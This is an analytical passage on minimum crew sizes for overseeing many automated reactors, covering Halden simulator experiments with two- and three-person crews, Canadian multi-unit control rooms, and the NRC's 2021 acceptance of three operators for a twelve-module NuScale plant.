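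The operators oversaw conventional automation, not AI, but their job of watching several largely self-regulating units from one room is close to the one Aker BP plans for its two operators at Yggdrasil.

### Six small reactors in one control room

A small modular reactor produces less power than a conventional one, and some designers plan to run several from one control room. Many designs have passive safety systems, which cool the reactor by gravity or natural circulation and need less human action in an emergency. Designers therefore expect to need fewer operators per reactor.

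In an experiment reported in *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors* (Arigi and Eitrheim, 2024), 20 licensed operators from the United States and Sweden worked in four crews of two and four crews of three. Each crew ran six simulated reactors. The researchers chose six partly because one person had controlled three in a 2019 study on a simpler simulator (Blackett, 2023, *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator*). Each reactor had two workstation screens, and a large shared screen showed the most important readings and trends for all six. None of the operators had worked with this type of reactor or run more than one reactor at a time.

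The first scenario lasted about ten minutes, and nothing went wrong in it. Three more scenarios of 15 to 20 minutes added planned tasks and faults on a growing number of reactors. The researchers gave the three-person crews a fifth scenario to increase their workload, with planned tasks on three reactors and faults on two. All crews could organise themselves as they liked. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them after each scenario.

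Most two-person crews split the control room down the middle, with three reactors each. In three-person crews, each operator had two adjacent reactors. Most pairs began with peer-checking, in which a second person verifies each action. This occupies both members of a pair and leaves nobody to watch the other reactors. In a crew of three, one person could act and another check while the third watched all six reactors.

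This monitor had a narrow role and a very large span. The job wasn't permanent and often passed to whoever had the fewest tasks at the time. Some crews combined it with other work. Monitoring sometimes suffered when a colleague called the monitor away to check an action.

### The power rise that the pairs missed

All four three-person crews spotted the power rise on the large shared screen. The two-person crews had the same screen but spent less time monitoring the plant as a whole and relied more on alarms to detect problems.

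A few minutes' delay doesn't have to cause an accident, because reactors shut down automatically if the power goes too high, but the delay gives the crew less time to avoid the shutdown.

With only eight crews, the result could be a coincidence, though not a very likely one. If crew size made no difference, the chance that the four quick crews would be the four three-person crews is one in 70.

Unequal training makes the result less certain. The first two crews learned about the simulator in a classroom from pictures of its displays, while later crews practised on the simulator itself, which seemed to prepare them better. Since the researchers began with pairs, half of the two-person crews and none of the three-person crews probably had the classroom training. Without those two crews, two slow pairs and four quick three-person crews remain, and the probability of such a split arising by chance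 rises to one in 15. Arigi and Eitrheim also present the power rise as an example and don't give detection times for every fault, so the usual difference between the crew sizes may be smaller.

The experiment can't show whether the third person helped by taking a dedicated monitoring role or just by being another person watching. To find out, researchers would have to assign a dedicated monitor in some crews of each size and forbid the role in others. A dedicated monitor is probably less tempted to leave the work to someone else, because no colleague is doing the same check.

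### Why the workload ratings stayed level

After each scenario, every operator rated their workload from 1 to 10. The ratings rose as the scenarios became harder, but Arigi and Eitrheim found no systematic difference between crew sizes. They suggest that the crews adjusted their working methods to keep the workload within limits.

The two-person crews coped mainly by giving up safeguards. In the harder scenarios they stopped peer-checking every action, and when a fault appeared they typically paused their current task to deal with it, without arranging for anyone to check or monitor. The three-person crews also paused and postponed tasks, but often to keep their checks and monitoring going, though they also sometimes dropped a peer-check to do two tasks at once.

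As a hypothetical example of how much this can reduce a crew's work, suppose a 20-minute scenario requires 12 minutes of control actions, and the second person takes as long to check each action as the first takes to carry it out.

| Way of working | Acting and checking, in person-minutes | Utilisation | Time with nobody free to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, every action checked | 24 of 40 | 60% | 12 minutes |
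| Two people, no checks, both act at once | 12 of 40 | 30% | 6 minutes |
| Two people, no checks, one acts at a time | 12 of 40 | 30% | None |
| Three people, every action checked | 24 of 60 | 40% | None |

Without checks, the pair is less busy than the crew of three. The pair would therefore do better on a workload rating, even though nobody verifies their actions and, if both act at once, nobody watches the plant for six minutes. The third row suggests that pairs could easily improve by taking turns to act, but this works only if the free operator watches all six reactors, not just their own three.

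The ratings don't prove that the workload was equal, either. Operators gave a single number for each whole scenario, aloud in an interview. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a modest difference. If ratings typically vary by two points from person to person, a comparison of eight operators working in pairs with twelve working in threes would detect a true difference of one point less than a fifth of the time.

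Both two-person and three-person crews struggled when several reactors needed attention. Operators in both groups said they felt uncomfortable with simultaneous failures and preferred to handle one thing at a time. They usually talked less as the work became more complicated, and some wrongly assumed that a colleague was dealing with a task. Adding a third person doesn't prevent such mistakes, and it gives the crew one more person to keep track of.

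### Fixed order and short scenarios

Every crew met the scenarios in the same order, from easy to hard. The pairs may have dropped their peer-checks because the workload became too heavy, or because they were getting used to an unfamiliar plant and abandoning habits from their home plants that didn't suit it. Arigi and Eitrheim had the impression that operators were gradually searching for new routines. Giving some crews a quiet scenario after the hardest one would have helped separate the two explanations, because a crew that had dropped its checks only for lack of time should have resumed them.

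The scenarios were also too short to test how well a dedicated monitor would do on a real shift. None lasted longer than about 20 minutes, and in the experiments Bainbridge cited, attention faded after half an hour. Someone who notices a power rise in seconds during a busy test might miss it after three uneventful hours on a night shift. Crews would probably have to rotate the job on a fixed schedule. The Halden crews passed it to whoever was free, which may leave the same person monitoring through a long quiet period.

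Keeping a third person on duty around the clock takes five or six more employees, assuming the same working hours as in the earlier Yggdrasil estimate. If the detection result holds up, the extra wages would buy faster detection and more reliable peer-checks, which workload ratings don't measure.

### When two people seemed to beat four

By contrast, Arigi and Eitrheim summarise an older Halden study as showing that two-person crews in an advanced plant performed better than four-person crews. The original report, Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000), *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, supports that conclusion less strongly than their summary suggests.

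Eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland each ran a single simulated reactor. Four used Loviisa's own training simulator, which represented a conventional plant. The other four worked in the Halden laboratory, which represented an advanced plant with more automation, computer displays and faults that developed more slowly. In each setting, two crews had four members. The other two crews had three members each in the conventional plant and two each in the advanced plant. In the two-member crews, the supervisor also had to work as one of the operators.

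The crews dealt with five accidents in random order, each lasting between 1 and 2.5 hours. The researchers froze the simulator several times during each accident to ask the crews what the plant was doing and to collect NASA-TLX workload ratings. Trained observers scored how well the crews performed.

In the conventional plant, crews of four did better than crews of three. In the advanced plant, observers scored the two-person crews slightly higher than the four-person crews, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two-person crews did have significantly better situation awareness. The four-person crews' awareness dropped so much during the faults that, at their worst, their answers were only slightly better than guesses.

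Hallbert and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the compact Halden control room suited a small crew, while Loviisa's suited a larger one. That is plausible, but only two two-person crews took part, and one unusually good crew could have produced the result. The statistical test made the evidence look stronger than it was, because it appears to have treated 110 sets of answers from 22 people in eight crews as independent. The researchers also discussed results that only approached the 20% significance level, to avoid overlooking a real effect of crew size. At that threshold, when crew size has no effect, one test in five will still suggest that it does.

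The smaller crews handled the critical tasks as well as the larger crews, but did worse at cooling the reactor down and stabilising it afterwards. Hallbert and colleagues thought these crews had dropped tasks that seemed less important, much as the later pairs dropped peer-checks.

This time, smaller crews reported a higher workload on average across the two settings, and most of the extra work fell on the supervisor. The two supervisors who doubled as operators gave higher ratings than anyone else. They worried about keeping an overview while taking part in the response, having to call authorities and plant management, and being left alone when the other operator went to check something in the plant. In the advanced plant, though, the average ratings of two-person and four-person crews did not differ significantly, so a crew-wide average could have hidden the supervisors' overload.

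The ratings may have been more informative than those in the later study because operators gave them several times per accident and rated six aspects of the work. The accidents also lasted much longer and required more action, so the crews could safely postpone fewer tasks.

Differences in training complicate the comparison between the two plants. The crews at Halden had two and a half days to learn the simulator, while those at Loviisa needed about two hours because they already knew theirs. Halden crews reported a higher workload but performed better, and some of the extra effort probably came from using unfamiliar automation. Their workload ratings might have fallen after a few months in the job.

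### Three people with one reactor or two

A third Halden experiment kept the crew at three people and varied the number of reactors. Nine crews each ran four scenarios with one reactor and four with two. The researchers' summary appears in Johnsen (2010), *Fremtidige driftsformer og kontrollsystemer*, a report of a Norwegian meeting on human factors in control rooms.

When the crew ran one plant, it had a reactor operator, a turbine operator and a shift supervisor, as most crews do today. When it ran two plants, a "main operator" ran all of the first, which was highly automated. An assistant controlled the turbine side of the second plant, whose reactor side was fully automatic, and helped with the first when needed. A "work manager" was responsible for both plants and decided who should help where.

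The crews performed their tasks less well with two plants than with one, and worst during the difficult part of a scenario. In *Nye driftsformer i kjernekraft*, Berg (2013) writes that the main operators and work managers also reported a higher workload with two plants. Three main operators felt that looking after both the reactor and turbine sides was more than they could handle, and some work managers prioritized one plant over the other.

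Situation awareness, however, was better with two plants when the crew had a display that showed what the automation was doing and would do next, though the statistical support was borderline (p = 0.051). The researchers thought crews might have concentrated on keeping an overview at the expense of their tasks, the opposite of what the pairs in the later study did. The display could explain the difference, since it gave operators a quick way to follow the automation while they worked.

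In this experiment, three-person crews ran either one process or two. Arigi and Eitrheim first describe this design correctly, but later write that smaller crews had better situation awareness than larger ones, although all the crews were the same size. Crews running two processes had fewer people per reactor because they had twice as many reactors to run. The result is therefore evidence about the number of processes a crew runs, and doesn't show that removing a person improves awareness.

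The experiment also exposed a problem with calling for help only when a fault became too much for the main operator. The assistant arrived without knowing what had happened or what the main operator had tried. He needed time to catch up, and the main operator had to guide him at the busiest moment. Someone who had been monitoring both plants all along could have joined in sooner. Yggdrasil's support team may have the same difficulty if the control-room operators call on it only after a fault has become serious.

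### How Canadian control rooms regained their staff

Some Canadian nuclear stations have run four reactors from one control room for decades, so they provide experience of the long shifts that simulator studies leave out. Halden researchers visited several in 2008. Berg reports that the original design had one operator for each reactor and one supervisor for all four. The number of operators gradually rose to two per reactor during normal operation, with at least two more available to help where needed.

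There are now ten operators instead of four. If one reactor has a fault, three or four people can work on it. If the grid fails and disturbs all four reactors at once, each reactor gets one to three people. The extra operators therefore help most when faults occur one at a time.

Berg attributes the increase partly to international safety requirements and partly to the risk of a disturbance on several reactors at once, so it doesn't prove that the original crews performed badly. The larger staff could also crowd the control area, with as many as 37 people in a space designed for six to ten.

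### What newer research has yet to settle

*Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors* reports that the number of reactors one operator can safely monitor is still debated, especially for emergencies. It says small crews will probably have some form of outside support team, at least in exceptional circumstances. IFE, the institute that runs the Halden laboratory, lists human-automation collaboration and multi-unit operation among its research topics there for 2024 to 2026. Arigi and Eitrheim planned to study the supervisor next, who has traditionally been the person with time to monitor the whole plant.

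A company choosing a crew size can run its own test before those results are available. In a simulator, it can give its operators a demanding job on one unit, start a slow fault that triggers no alarm on another, and time how long they take to notice. Running the test late in a night shift as well as at the start of a day shift would cover the quiet hours that the Halden experiments left out. Aker BP could run such a test in its own simulator, with two operators and then with three, before Yggdrasil starts production.

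## Three operators for twelve reactors: the NuScale decision

In May 2021 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted that three licensed operators are enough to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room. NuScale Power, the American company that designed the reactors, had first proposed six operators. It tested crews of both sizes in a simulator, and both passed. The NRC gave at least as much weight to the reactor's design as to these tests, because a NuScale reactor can reach a safe state and stay there for three days without operator action.

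The automation was conventional, not AI, but the published record shows in unusual detail how a regulator decided the minimum number of people needed to oversee many automated units.

### The staffing rule and the shift technical advisor

The US federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets the minimum number of licensed operators by the number of reactors and control rooms. A site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators, who are licensed to direct others, and two reactor operators on each shift. The regulation sets no minimum for more than two reactors in one control room. It also requires a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, so a full NuScale plant would need twelve people at the controls.

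That is a large crew for the electricity produced. Each reactor in the original design generates 50 megawatts, so twelve generate 600. A conventional 1,000-megawatt reactor with the minimum crew of four has one licensed operator for every 250 megawatts. NuScale would have one for every 50 megawatts with twelve operators, every 100 with six and every 200 with three. Even the crew of three is slightly larger per megawatt than a conventional crew, but it was new in having only one operator for every four reactors.

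The second requirement that NuScale wanted to change followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the crew misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. The NRC then ordered every nuclear plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by January 1980. Doane (2021), then the NRC's executive director for operations, explained this history to the commissioners in *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design*. The advisor needed a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The job was to advise the shift supervisor, and the original guidance barred the advisor from operating controls or commanding the crew.

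The advisor had a narrow role, created to give the crew an independent view. The NRC meant it to be temporary. In 1980 it said plants might drop the advisor once they had better-qualified supervisors and better control rooms, but it never defined how much better these had to be. In 1985 it allowed a senior operator with the right degree to also serve as the advisor, and preferred this arrangement. Every operating American power reactor still had an advisor in 2021, though often one with other duties.

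### Six operators in 2016, three in 2019

In 2015, NuScale proposed a crew of six for its twelve-reactor design. The shift manager, control room supervisor and technical advisor would hold senior licences, and three reactor operators would work under them. In *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its review of the design, the regulator (NRC) lists NuScale's reasons for expecting six to be enough: passive safety systems, simple operation, extensive automation and few important human actions.

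The full test reports are confidential, but *NuScale Power, LLC Submittal of the Approved Version of NuScale Topical Report* (Shaver, 2021) includes the approved plan, the NRC's evaluation and NuScale's answers to the NRC's questions. In August 2016, two six-person crews each ran three scenarios on a simulator of the twelve-reactor control room. The first scenario combined several safety-system failures, so the crew had to add water to a reactor's containment vessel to prevent core damage. The second disturbed several reactors at once. The third involved widespread failures of the automation and its displays.

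Both crews completed the required tasks in time. After a further validation of the whole control room, NuScale repeated the exercise in May 2019 with two crews of three. In each crew, one senior operator served as both shift manager and control room supervisor, the other two worked as reactor operators, and nobody served as technical advisor.

The 2019 crews faced three new scenarios:

- a leak that led to core damage whatever the crew did, which NuScale included to put them under stress
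- a severe event on one reactor during low-power or shutdown conditions, with further events on another
- a disturbance to all the reactors at once, after which the crew had to shut down the affected ones by hand.

NuScale timed the tasks, questioned operators about the state of the plant and collected NASA-TLX workload ratings. Observers, including one who had not worked on the design, watched each run. The three-person crews rehearsed for the formal test by running the 2016 scenarios, which allows a rough comparison with the six-person crews.

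| | 2016 test | 2019 rehearsal | 2019 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in each crew | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Scenarios | Original three | Original three | Three new ones |
| Time to add the water, by crew | 12 and 14 minutes | 10 and 15 minutes | Not published; within the limit |
| Average score for situation awareness | 93% | 93% | 97% |

NuScale's risk analysis allowed 56 minutes for adding the water, and crews had to finish within three-quarters of that, or 42 minutes, to pass. All four crews in the comparison therefore took at most slightly more than a third of the permitted time. NuScale looked more closely at any other timed task that took more than half the time available.

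In the 2019 test, average workload was 21 out of 100 for the first reactor operator, 18 for the supervisor and 13 for the second reactor operator. A supervisor gave the highest single rating, 80 for frustration, in the scenario where the crew could not succeed. The only unfinished task was an administrative one with no deadline, which the operators had put aside to deal with a fault.

### How much the trials prove

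These results are good, but they come from very few people. Six operators took part in 2019, three of them NuScale employees. Even if three-person crews failed a third of such scenarios, they would pass six independent runs in a row about 9% of the time. The actual runs weren't independent, since each crew did three of them.

The comparison with 2016 is also imperfect. For the earlier validation, the 2019 crews had each received 260 hours of classroom training and 120 hours in the simulator, followed by a refresher and another 30 hours of practice. NuScale had also improved the displays and procedures. Better training and equipment could have hidden a disadvantage of having fewer people. NuScale also couldn't rule out that someone had seen the 2016 scenarios, which were on a company drive, although both it and the NRC thought this unlikely.

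Situation-awareness scores between 90% and 100% make it hard to tell a good crew from a very good one. Because both crew sizes passed, the trials don't show how small a crew could get before it failed, or how close three people are to that point.

### What the design removed from the operators' work

The NRC's case for three operators depends on how little they have to do in an emergency. Its safety analysis assumes that operators take no action in any design-basis event, an accident that the plant must be built to withstand. Automatic systems put each reactor in a safe state for at least 72 hours, even if some equipment fails. For rarer accidents involving several failures, the risk analysis identified only two important human actions. One operator can do either from the control room, and neither has to be done immediately.

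The displays also removed part of the technical advisor's work. At a conventional reactor, the advisor checks the critical safety functions, such as core cooling, by piecing together separate readings. NuScale's software monitors these functions continuously for every reactor, alerts the crew when a function is threatened, and links the alert to the relevant procedure. The procedures are symptom-based, so an operator can respond to the readings without first working out the cause.

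In NuScale's operating concept, one operator's main job is to watch all twelve reactors while the others concentrate on particular tasks. Halden's later experiments suggest why this matters, since crews of three could spare someone to watch the whole plant but crews of two often couldn't.

The argument applies poorly to plants where operators must step in when the automation can't handle a fault. An overfilling distillation column won't stay safe for three days without intervention. A refinery that wanted to copy NuScale's staffing would first have to install automatic cut-offs that make prompt intervention unnecessary.

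### Who took over the advisor's job

In its analysis, NuScale had assigned 32 tasks to the technical advisor. When it reviewed them, it added five by splitting some into smaller steps and deleted ten, mostly duplicates, which left 27. Seventeen of these were oversight tasks that the control room supervisor already shared, so the supervisor would now do them alone. Eight concerned the emergency plan and went to the shift manager, with help from the plant's emergency organisation. The last two were routine notifications that could wait.

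Removing duplicated duties adds little to the supervisor's workload, but the advisor was there partly to duplicate the supervisor's thinking. The NRC raised this problem in 2020, pointing out that someone who is both shift manager and supervisor can't advise himself. NuScale answered that the second senior operator, working as a reactor operator, had the same training and could give an independent assessment. It added that there would be time to call engineers outside the control room.

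The NRC agreed in its evaluation, after its staff had watched recordings of the trials and seen that the second senior operator was free enough to help. The staff also decided that nobody on shift needed a degree, because operators now study the relevant physics and engineering, practise responding to accidents in a simulator and would have time to consult someone more expert. Doane told the commissioners that the approach was the first of its kind and had implications for their policy, and that the staff would judge similar requests from other designers case by case.

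NuScale's second senior operator is less independent than the advisor the role replaced. Under the original guidance the advisor had no controls to operate, but the second senior operator does, and so may be busy when the supervisor needs a second opinion. The operator also uses the same displays and has had the same training as the supervisor, so the two are more likely to misunderstand a fault in the same way. However, plants had long been allowed to combine the advisor's job with a senior operator's, so at many of them the advisor was already only partly independent.

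### Conditions and the people outside the count

The NRC did not rewrite the rule. It approved a technical argument that a future plant owner can use when asking for an exemption, and only if the plant still fits the argument. The main conditions are:

- The safety analysis credits no operator actions in design-basis events.
- There are only two important human actions, both easy to recognise and possible for one operator in the control room.
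- The displays keep the automatic safety monitoring, prioritised alarms, linked procedures and trends for every reactor.
- Operators receive the specified engineering, accident and plant training.

An owner must also examine any departure from the staffing assumptions behind the trials. A similar rule would be useful for AI-run plants but harder to apply, because retraining a model could change how often operators need to intervene without changing any of the screens.

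Those staffing assumptions give much of the plant's work to people other than the three operators. A separate team handles refuelling, with an additional senior licence holder who supervises fuel movements and has no other duties. A work control centre takes over some planning and paperwork. The three operators don't serve in the fire brigade or the emergency medical team. The future owner decides how many unlicensed operators the plant needs, and the trials did not test the number of maintenance technicians.

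In some of the recorded runs, NRC staff saw the supervisor spend a lot of time on the telephone while both reactor operators were busy. They worried that he would lose command of the room, so they had NuScale explicitly state the assumption that an unlicensed operator would handle calls to outside agencies during emergencies. The approved minimum is therefore three licensed operators plus a communicator, not counting anyone who works in the plant.

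Some of the greatest risks are also outside the control room. In its earlier review, the NRC noted that the main contributor to the risk of core damage during low-power and shutdown operation was a crane dropping a reactor module while moving it. The crane's supplier was to design its controls, and that work was at an early stage. If each reactor refuels every two years, a twelve-reactor plant refuels one every two months. Giving this work to another team keeps it from distracting the control-room crew, but it adds to the other team's burden and requires hand-offs between the two.

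At the 1,600 working hours a year assumed earlier, having three fewer posts to staff around the clock still means about 16 fewer licensed employees. The owner's net savings depend on how many people it hires for jobs outside the count.

### When only two are in the room

The minimum of three operators applies to the whole site. One senior operator must always be in the control room and another licensed operator at the controls, but the third may be elsewhere on the site. The crew may also fall below three for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent. A fault could therefore begin with only two people watching the twelve reactors, whereas all the trials started with three in the control room.

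The NRC asked about starting a validation test with one operator outside the control room. According to the answers in Shaver, NuScale thought this would mainly test whether the other two could call that operator back, which other parts of the validation had covered. The two could begin stabilising the reactors as soon as they recognised the event. NRC staff accepted this because each of the two important actions needs only one person and there is plenty of time to do it.

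That shows whether two people can act, but not how quickly they would notice a problem, and the pairs at Halden were slow to notice. Given the margins above, a delay of a few minutes would probably matter little to the safety of a NuScale reactor, but one more trial with the third operator outside would have measured the delay with little extra effort.

### Shared failures and quiet nights

An obvious concern with running twelve reactors from one control room is that a single event, such as a loss of grid power, could disturb all of them. NuScale tested this kind of event. In the last of the 2019 scenarios, the crew had many shutdown steps to perform but no time pressure. The 2016 trials were more extreme and included large failures of the digital control system that its designers didn't consider credible.

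NRC staff reasoned that crews who could manage these severe events could also manage milder ones that required fewer actions. This reasoning is convincing for workload but less so for detection. A disturbance on every reactor is hard to miss, but a slow drift on one of twelve, or a false reading like the one at Texas City, may produce almost no work until somebody notices it. If the main displays were wrong, the operators could compare them with a separate safety display that has its own sensors and two independent channels for each reactor, but they would still need a reason to check it.

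NuScale softened its claim about the trials after a question from the NRC. In its first draft, it said the trials bounded the expected workload, meaning that nothing worse was likely. In the approved version, it said only that the scenarios were representative of the heaviest workload the operators might face. Four crews and six scenarios across both tests support this weaker claim much better than the original one.

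A larger gap is that nobody tested whether the crews would stay alert through a long, quiet shift, because NuScale designed every scenario to be demanding. Even in those scenarios, the second reactor operator's workload averaged 13 out of 100, so an ordinary night might involve very little activity. The NRC recorded that NuScale's 2016 criteria set both a lower and an upper limit for acceptable workload, which implies that the company knew boredom could be a problem.

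The NRC's evaluation defines a crew as adequate if it succeeds in the most demanding tasks, so it doesn't address this directly. The closest it comes is the argument that alarms will attract the operators' attention and that the reactors don't need an immediate response. Simulator training and the practice operators get from overseeing many reactors would also slow the loss of skill. An owner could use the night-shift simulator test from the previous section to check how alert the operators stay.

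### The US460 design and Part 53

The 2021 approval remains a basis for exemption requests, but nobody has yet operated a NuScale plant. The NRC's certification of the original twelve-reactor design, which became final in 2023, keeps the crew of six. An owner using that certification would need an exemption to reduce the crew to three.

NuScale has since moved to a larger version, the US460, with six reactors of 77 megawatts each. The NRC approved the design in May 2025. If an owner used three operators there, each would have two reactors instead of four, but the more powerful reactors could need operator actions that the smaller ones didn't. The NRC considered this in its 2021 evaluation, which was based on NuScale's August 2020 plan for 60 megawatts per reactor. It concluded that the conditions covered this possibility, because the owner would have to analyse the workload again if the new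 design failed to meet them.

The US460 control room was unfinished when the regulator reviewed it. In NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, the corresponding chapter for the new design, the staff accepted NuScale's completed staffing analysis. For the displays, they accepted only a plan for finishing and testing them. A crew must pass a validation test in the simulator before the plant can operate. If the crew fails a scenario, the owner may correct the problem and still meet the requirement. The displays used to justify removing the advisor in 2021 must therefore be validated again.

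Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors, would make arguments like NuScale's routine. Under the version the NRC proposed in October 2024, a company would submit a staffing plan backed by analysis and tests instead of seeking an exemption from a fixed staffing table. The company would have to show how operators could reach someone with engineering expertise at all times, but it would no longer need a dedicated shift technical advisor.

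The proposal relaxes the rules most for plants that can keep accidents within safety limits without human help. Their owners could train and examine operators under a general licence, so the NRC wouldn't license each person. These operators would need to be able to receive plant data, shut the reactor down from wherever they were working and send staff to the site, which could allow remote control. The automation could run the plant for long periods, but someone would have to remain responsible for the plant throughout. The proposal sets no general limit on how many reactors that person could oversee, so each company would have to justify its own number.
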